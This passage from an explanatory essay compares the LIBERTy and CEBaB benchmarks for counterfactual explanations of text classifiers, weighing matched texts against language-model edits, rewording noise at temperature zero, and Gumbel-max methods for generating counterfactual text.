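| Volunteering | 0.2 × education + 0.3 × status + noise | −0.3 | −0.30: no | 0.20: no |
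| Certificates | 0.15 × (education + experience) + noise | 0.1 | 0.25: no | 0.40: no |
| Quality | 0.3 × (education + volunteering + certificates + experience) + noise | 0.1 | 0.40: not recommended | 0.70: potential hire |

The counterfactual applicant is a man with a bachelor's degree and a medium socioeconomic status. The reference effect is the hiring model's output for his statement minus its output for the original woman's, so it is a total effect. A CEBaB worker told to change only the gender would have written about a man with a high school education.

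### Three datasets

| | Workplace violence | Disease detection | CV screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A nurse's interview with a human resources officer | A patient's post on a medical forum | A job applicant's personal statement |
| Label to predict | No, verbal or physical violence | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | Three levels of quality |
| Pairs | 1,317 | 932 | 998 |
| Average words per text | 351 | 311 | 313 |
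| Concept values that readers found in the text | 97.9% | 100% | 84.7% |
| Plausibility of the pair, out of 5 | 4.63 | 4.62 | 4.07 |

Each test text has counterfactuals for three randomly chosen changes. Each dataset also has 1,500 unpaired texts for training the models that will be explained and 500 for the explanation methods. In the disease dataset, the causal arrows start from the label because the disease causes the symptoms.

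Thirteen annotators checked samples of the texts and rated them highly for coherence (4.79 out of 5) and fluency (4.85), but could not find about one in seven of the concept values in the personal statements. Toker and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4o filters socially sensitive content more heavily. If a statement never mentions the applicant's race, the computed effect of changing race may reflect only how GPT-4o reworded the rest of the statement.

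### The ranking turns round

On CEBaB, edits by language models explained other models' outputs much better than matched texts did. LIBERTy reverses that order. Its generated edits come from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which receives the original text and instructions to change one concept. These are the errors averaged over five explained models (lower is better), with order-faithfulness in the last column (higher is better):

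| Method | Violence | Disease | CVs | Average error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit by Gemini | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Match by general-purpose text similarity | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Match by concept labels (Approx) | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Match by fine-tuned encoder | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

The best method trains DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, to predict the dataset's label. It then looks for texts that have the target concept value and that DeBERTa represents similarly to the original text.

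The fine-tuned encoder leads partly because one of the five explained models is also a DeBERTa trained to predict the same label, so the matching network is nearly a copy of it. The encoder's error is 0.16 for that model but 0.48 for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o's ratings of the personal statements, Gemini's edits have the lowest error of any method, at 0.43 against 0.50 for the fine-tuned encoder.

Approx is the fairer comparison because both benchmarks tested it. On CEBaB its average error was 0.58, against 0.30 to 0.32 for ChatGPT's edits. On LIBERTy it has 0.45 against 0.55 for Gemini's. The reversal is smaller than the gap between 0.34 and 0.55 suggests, but it is still there. (Matching on LIBERTy averages over the three best matches, which helps a little. On CEBaB, though, Approx lost to a single ChatGPT edit even when it averaged over ten.)

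### Do human-written references reward imitation?

Toker and colleagues attribute the earlier ranking to CEBaB's use of human edits. People and language models both write counterfactuals by changing the original as little as possible, so their texts are similar, especially when the originals are short and simple. A test against human edits is therefore "an evaluation of how well models mimic human editing" and does not assess causal effects.

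The first half of this criticism seems right to me. If a crowdworker and ChatGPT both replace a diner's praise with "the food was terrible", the measured error will be low even if hardly any diner would have written that.

But a human-written reference still measures the causal effect of the edit on the explained model's output, though it is uncertain whether worse food would have changed the review in the same way. Similarity between an edit and its reference isn't always a flaw in the test, either. Both keep what the diner wrote about the decor, and a method should get credit for leaving that unchanged.

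Imitation of the particular workers who wrote CEBaB's edits also explains little of the earlier result. T5, which was trained on thousands of those edits, did only slightly better than ChatGPT, which was given no examples. If imitation matters, the models must be imitating something more general, such as the habit of making small edits.

### Four explanations for the reversal

LIBERTy differs from CEBaB in almost every respect, so imitation is only one possible reason why the ranking changed.

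The references may have changed from direct to total effects. Gemini may not account for the fact that a male applicant would also have a bachelor's degree in LIBERTy's invented world, and no edit of the text could supply that information. This must reduce its accuracy somewhat, but two results show that it can't be the main reason. First, Approx also targets the direct effect, because it looks for a text in which all the other concepts stay the same. It would retrieve a text about a man with a high school education, yet it beats Gemini on the personal statements and the nurse interviews. Second, Gemini does worst on the disease posts, where direct and total effects hardly differ because five of the seven symptoms, including fever and dizziness, affect no other symptom.

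The comparison of four prompts on the personal statements could have settled how much total effects matter, but the paper describes one of the prompts in two incompatible ways. It says that the "Fix All" prompt told Gemini to keep all other concepts fixed, but the version printed in the appendix says that some linked concepts "may require adjustments". In the appendix, the "Only Change" prompt is the one that tells Gemini to leave everything else unchanged. If the printed prompts are the ones that Gemini received, the strictest prompt had the highest error (0.59) and the most permissive had the lowest (0.54). Letting Gemini adjust linked concepts would then help slightly, which is evidence against the idea that fixing everything works best. Even 0.54 is well above Approx's average error of 0.40 on the same three models.

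Length could also be responsible. A personal statement can mention the writer's education in several places, and an editor who changes one mention but misses another leaves the text inconsistent. CEBaB's reviews are shorter, so an editor has fewer chances to miss something. LIBERTy can't be used to test this explanation because all its texts are long. Gemini does best on the nurse interviews, which are the longest, but a 40-word difference in length is too small to tell us much.

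Matching may have won because the candidate texts came from the same source as the references. GPT-4o wrote both, using the same causal model and the same kinds of personas and templates. Toker and colleagues treat this as a merit, since the matched texts come from the process under study. But it also means that matched texts sound like GPT-4o, while edits include phrases written by Gemini. Three of the explained models were trained on GPT-4o's texts and may react oddly to anything else. For GPT-4o, which did not have this training, matching shows no clear advantage on the interviews or the personal statements. But matching still beats editing by a wide margin for GPT-4o on the disease posts (0.50 for Approx against 0.79), so this explanation is incomplete.

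The last explanation is that language models imitate human editors. Like the other explanations, it predicts that the models' edits will do well when measured against human edits and badly against anything else, which is what happened. The reported experiments largely rule out total effects as the main cause, but they can't distinguish between the remaining three explanations.

To separate the effect of text length from that of a shared writer, researchers could pay people to edit some of LIBERTy's personal statements, then score every method against both the human edits and GPT-4o's counterfactuals. If Gemini's edits beat matching when scored against the human edits but lost when scored against GPT-4o's counterfactuals, text length could not explain the difference, because the original texts would be the same. To test the effect of a shared writer, researchers could have another language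 model write the candidate texts for matching. If the charge of imitation is right, matching should still beat editing when scored against GPT-4o's counterfactuals.

### Exact effects in an invented world

LIBERTy's references are exact only for the process that Toker and colleagues wrote down. They drew on a study of violence against nurses, medical knowledge about symptoms, and American labour statistics, but invented the numbers. For example, they coded race as 0 for Black, 1 for Hispanic, 2 for white and 3 for Asian, with each step adding 0.4 to the education score, which is not a realistic description of the labour market.

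Toker and colleagues argue that an explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the model being explained, whether that model has learned real causes, invented ones or accidental correlations. A benchmark therefore needs precise interventions but doesn't have to represent the world realistically.

I think this reply is right about direct effects but incomplete about total effects, which depend on the world as well as on the model. If gender added 0.1 to the education score instead of 0.4, the male applicant's score would be 0.4, and he would have only a high school education. The hiring model would be the same, but the reference effect of gender would be different, so an explanation that was faithful in one invented world could be wrong in the other.

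Toker and colleagues report that proprietary models react much less to demographic concepts than the trained models do. But GPT-4o, the only proprietary model they tested, reacted more strongly to changes of race in the nurse interviews (0.72) than any of the three trained models (0.35 to 0.69). It reacted most to the nurse's department (1.20). In LIBERTy's causal model, a nurse's race affects which department the nurse works in, so changing the race can also change the department. GPT-4o may therefore be responding to the change of department, with little or no reaction to race itself.

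If only the explained model matters, as this defense of LIBERTy assumes, then CEBaB's human-written pairs are good evidence too. It is hard to defend LIBERTy on the ground that the real world is irrelevant while dismissing human edits on the ground that diners would have written something else.

A better defence of LIBERTy is that its data and its references come from the same process. In CEBaB, an explanation method that learns from diners' reviews has to predict the effect of crowdworkers' edits, and it may fail only because diners and crowdworkers write differently. LIBERTy has no such mismatch, and a method can in principle learn the true effects from the data it gets. LIBERTy is therefore the cleaner test of whether a method can recover effects at all, but it is weaker evidence about which method would work on real reviews, where nobody can match against texts from the same generator.

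### Temperature zero does not hold the wording still

At temperature zero, GPT-4o is meant to give the same output for the same prompt. But the prompts for the two texts of a pair differ, and a small difference in a prompt can change wording throughout the output. The published examples contain side edits much like those in CEBaB:

- When the marketing applicant's socioeconomic status rises from low to medium, she also acquires experience of leading teams, which her original statement doesn't mention.
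- When a nurse changes from male to female, the nurse moves from the psychiatric department to intensive care, as the causal model requires. But the man had first trained as a registered nurse, while the woman trained as a licensed practical nurse to get into the field quickly. The interviewer also asks some of the questions in a different order.
- When a patient's slight weakness disappears, the new post complains that it is difficult to keep up with the "youthful energy" of a niece and nephew, which sounds like weakness.

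These texts are still correct structural counterfactuals under the formal definition, because GPT-4o is part of the causal model and whatever it writes after the change counts as a consequence of the change. But someone who wants to know how a hiring model treats socioeconomic status will not want the answer to include the credit that model gives for leading teams. The difference in leadership experience between the texts is also wording noise, even though no random number produced it.

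Llama 3.1's results on the nurse interviews hint at how large the effect of rewording is. Toker and colleagues measure sensitivity by adding up the absolute changes in a model's output, so shifts in opposite directions can't cancel out. Llama's sensitivity to the seven concepts ranges only from 0.208 to 0.227. It seems unlikely that a nurse's gender, licence and seniority would affect a model's output almost equally. A simpler reading is that all seven concepts had little effect and the output changed because of the rewording, which would be about equally extensive whatever the concept. If so, a sensitivity of about 0.2 may not show that a concept had any effect, and GPT-4o's figures of 0.26 for years in nursing and 0.28 for licence type are barely above that level.

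Researchers could easily check this by changing something irrelevant in the prompt, such as the order in which it lists the concepts, and having GPT-4o write the original text again. Any shift in the explained model's output would then be due to wording alone. This variation in wording may also have contributed to the reversed ranking. Gemini's edits leave most of the text unchanged, so they tend to predict little change where rewording has changed the model's output. Matched texts vary in wording about as much as the references do, which gives them an advantage under a distance measure that compares only the size of effects.

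### Replaying a generator's random choices

Temperature zero removes chance from the writing. Two other groups keep chance but record it, so that they can use the same luck twice. A language model normally gives every possible next token a probability p and picks one at random. An equivalent procedure, the Gumbel-max trick, draws a random number g for each token from a particular bell-like distribution and picks the token with the highest total:

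next token = the one with the largest log p + g

This gives every token the same chance as before, but all the randomness now comes from the numbers g, which can serve as background variables. Suppose a model is about to describe a soup and gives "cold" a probability of 0.6 and "bland" 0.4, with g = 0.3 for "cold" and 0.5 for "bland". Adding g to the log probabilities gives −0.21 and −0.42, so the model writes "cold". If a change earlier in the text raises the probability of "cold" to 0.7, the model still writes "cold" with the same g. If the change lowers it to 0.4, the model writes "bland". With g fixed, a change can replace the chosen token only with one whose probability has risen relative to that of the chosen token.

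In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) save the state of the random number generator at every token and restore it after changing the text. Starting from the same random seed would not be enough, because the model receives part of the old text as input, so the random numbers would no longer line up with the same tokens. In tests on 2,000 prompts with two small open models, continuations generated from the restored states were closer to the originals than those generated with fresh random numbers.

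In one story, Captain Lyra finds a legendary island and ends up alone, having lost her crew and family. When Chatzi and colleagues renamed her Maeve and reused the same random numbers, the next sentence stayed word for word the same, but then the stories diverged and Maeve was reunited with her lost love. The new name had slightly altered the model's probabilities, which changed one token, and every later token depended on that one. Holding the noise fixed in LIBERTy would probably reduce the side edits without eliminating them.

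Saving the random numbers works only for texts that the model has yet to write. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) start from a finished text and draw random numbers that would have made the model write exactly those words. They then replay those numbers in an altered model. One test used a version of GPT-2 edited with an existing technique to place the Louvre in Rome. Only 54.6% of the replayed sentences moved the museum to Rome, and many changed other things. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian and its founding date from 1308 to 1108.

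Both papers point out that the counterfactual depends on how the model turns probabilities into choices. A program could instead divide a line into segments, one for each token and as long as its probability, and pick the token whose segment contains a single random number. Each ordinary output would have the same probability under both procedures, so no amount of output would show which one was right, but the counterfactual texts could differ. Researchers can choose the procedure for a computer program, but not for a diner, because no one knows how people pick one word over another.

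*Gumbel Machine* nevertheless applies the method to human writing. It recovers such random numbers from students' essays and summaries as if a language model had written them, then replays the numbers while instructing the model to write a version that deserves a different grade. It can also scale the numbers up to keep the new version closer to the student's. This is useful for teaching, but the new version is then no longer the structural counterfactual of the original, because the noise has a different strength in the two texts. For a restaurant review, the recovered numbers would describe the random draws a language model would have needed to write the diner's words, but not what the diner had expected of the lobster or how a bad one would have changed the rest of the evening.
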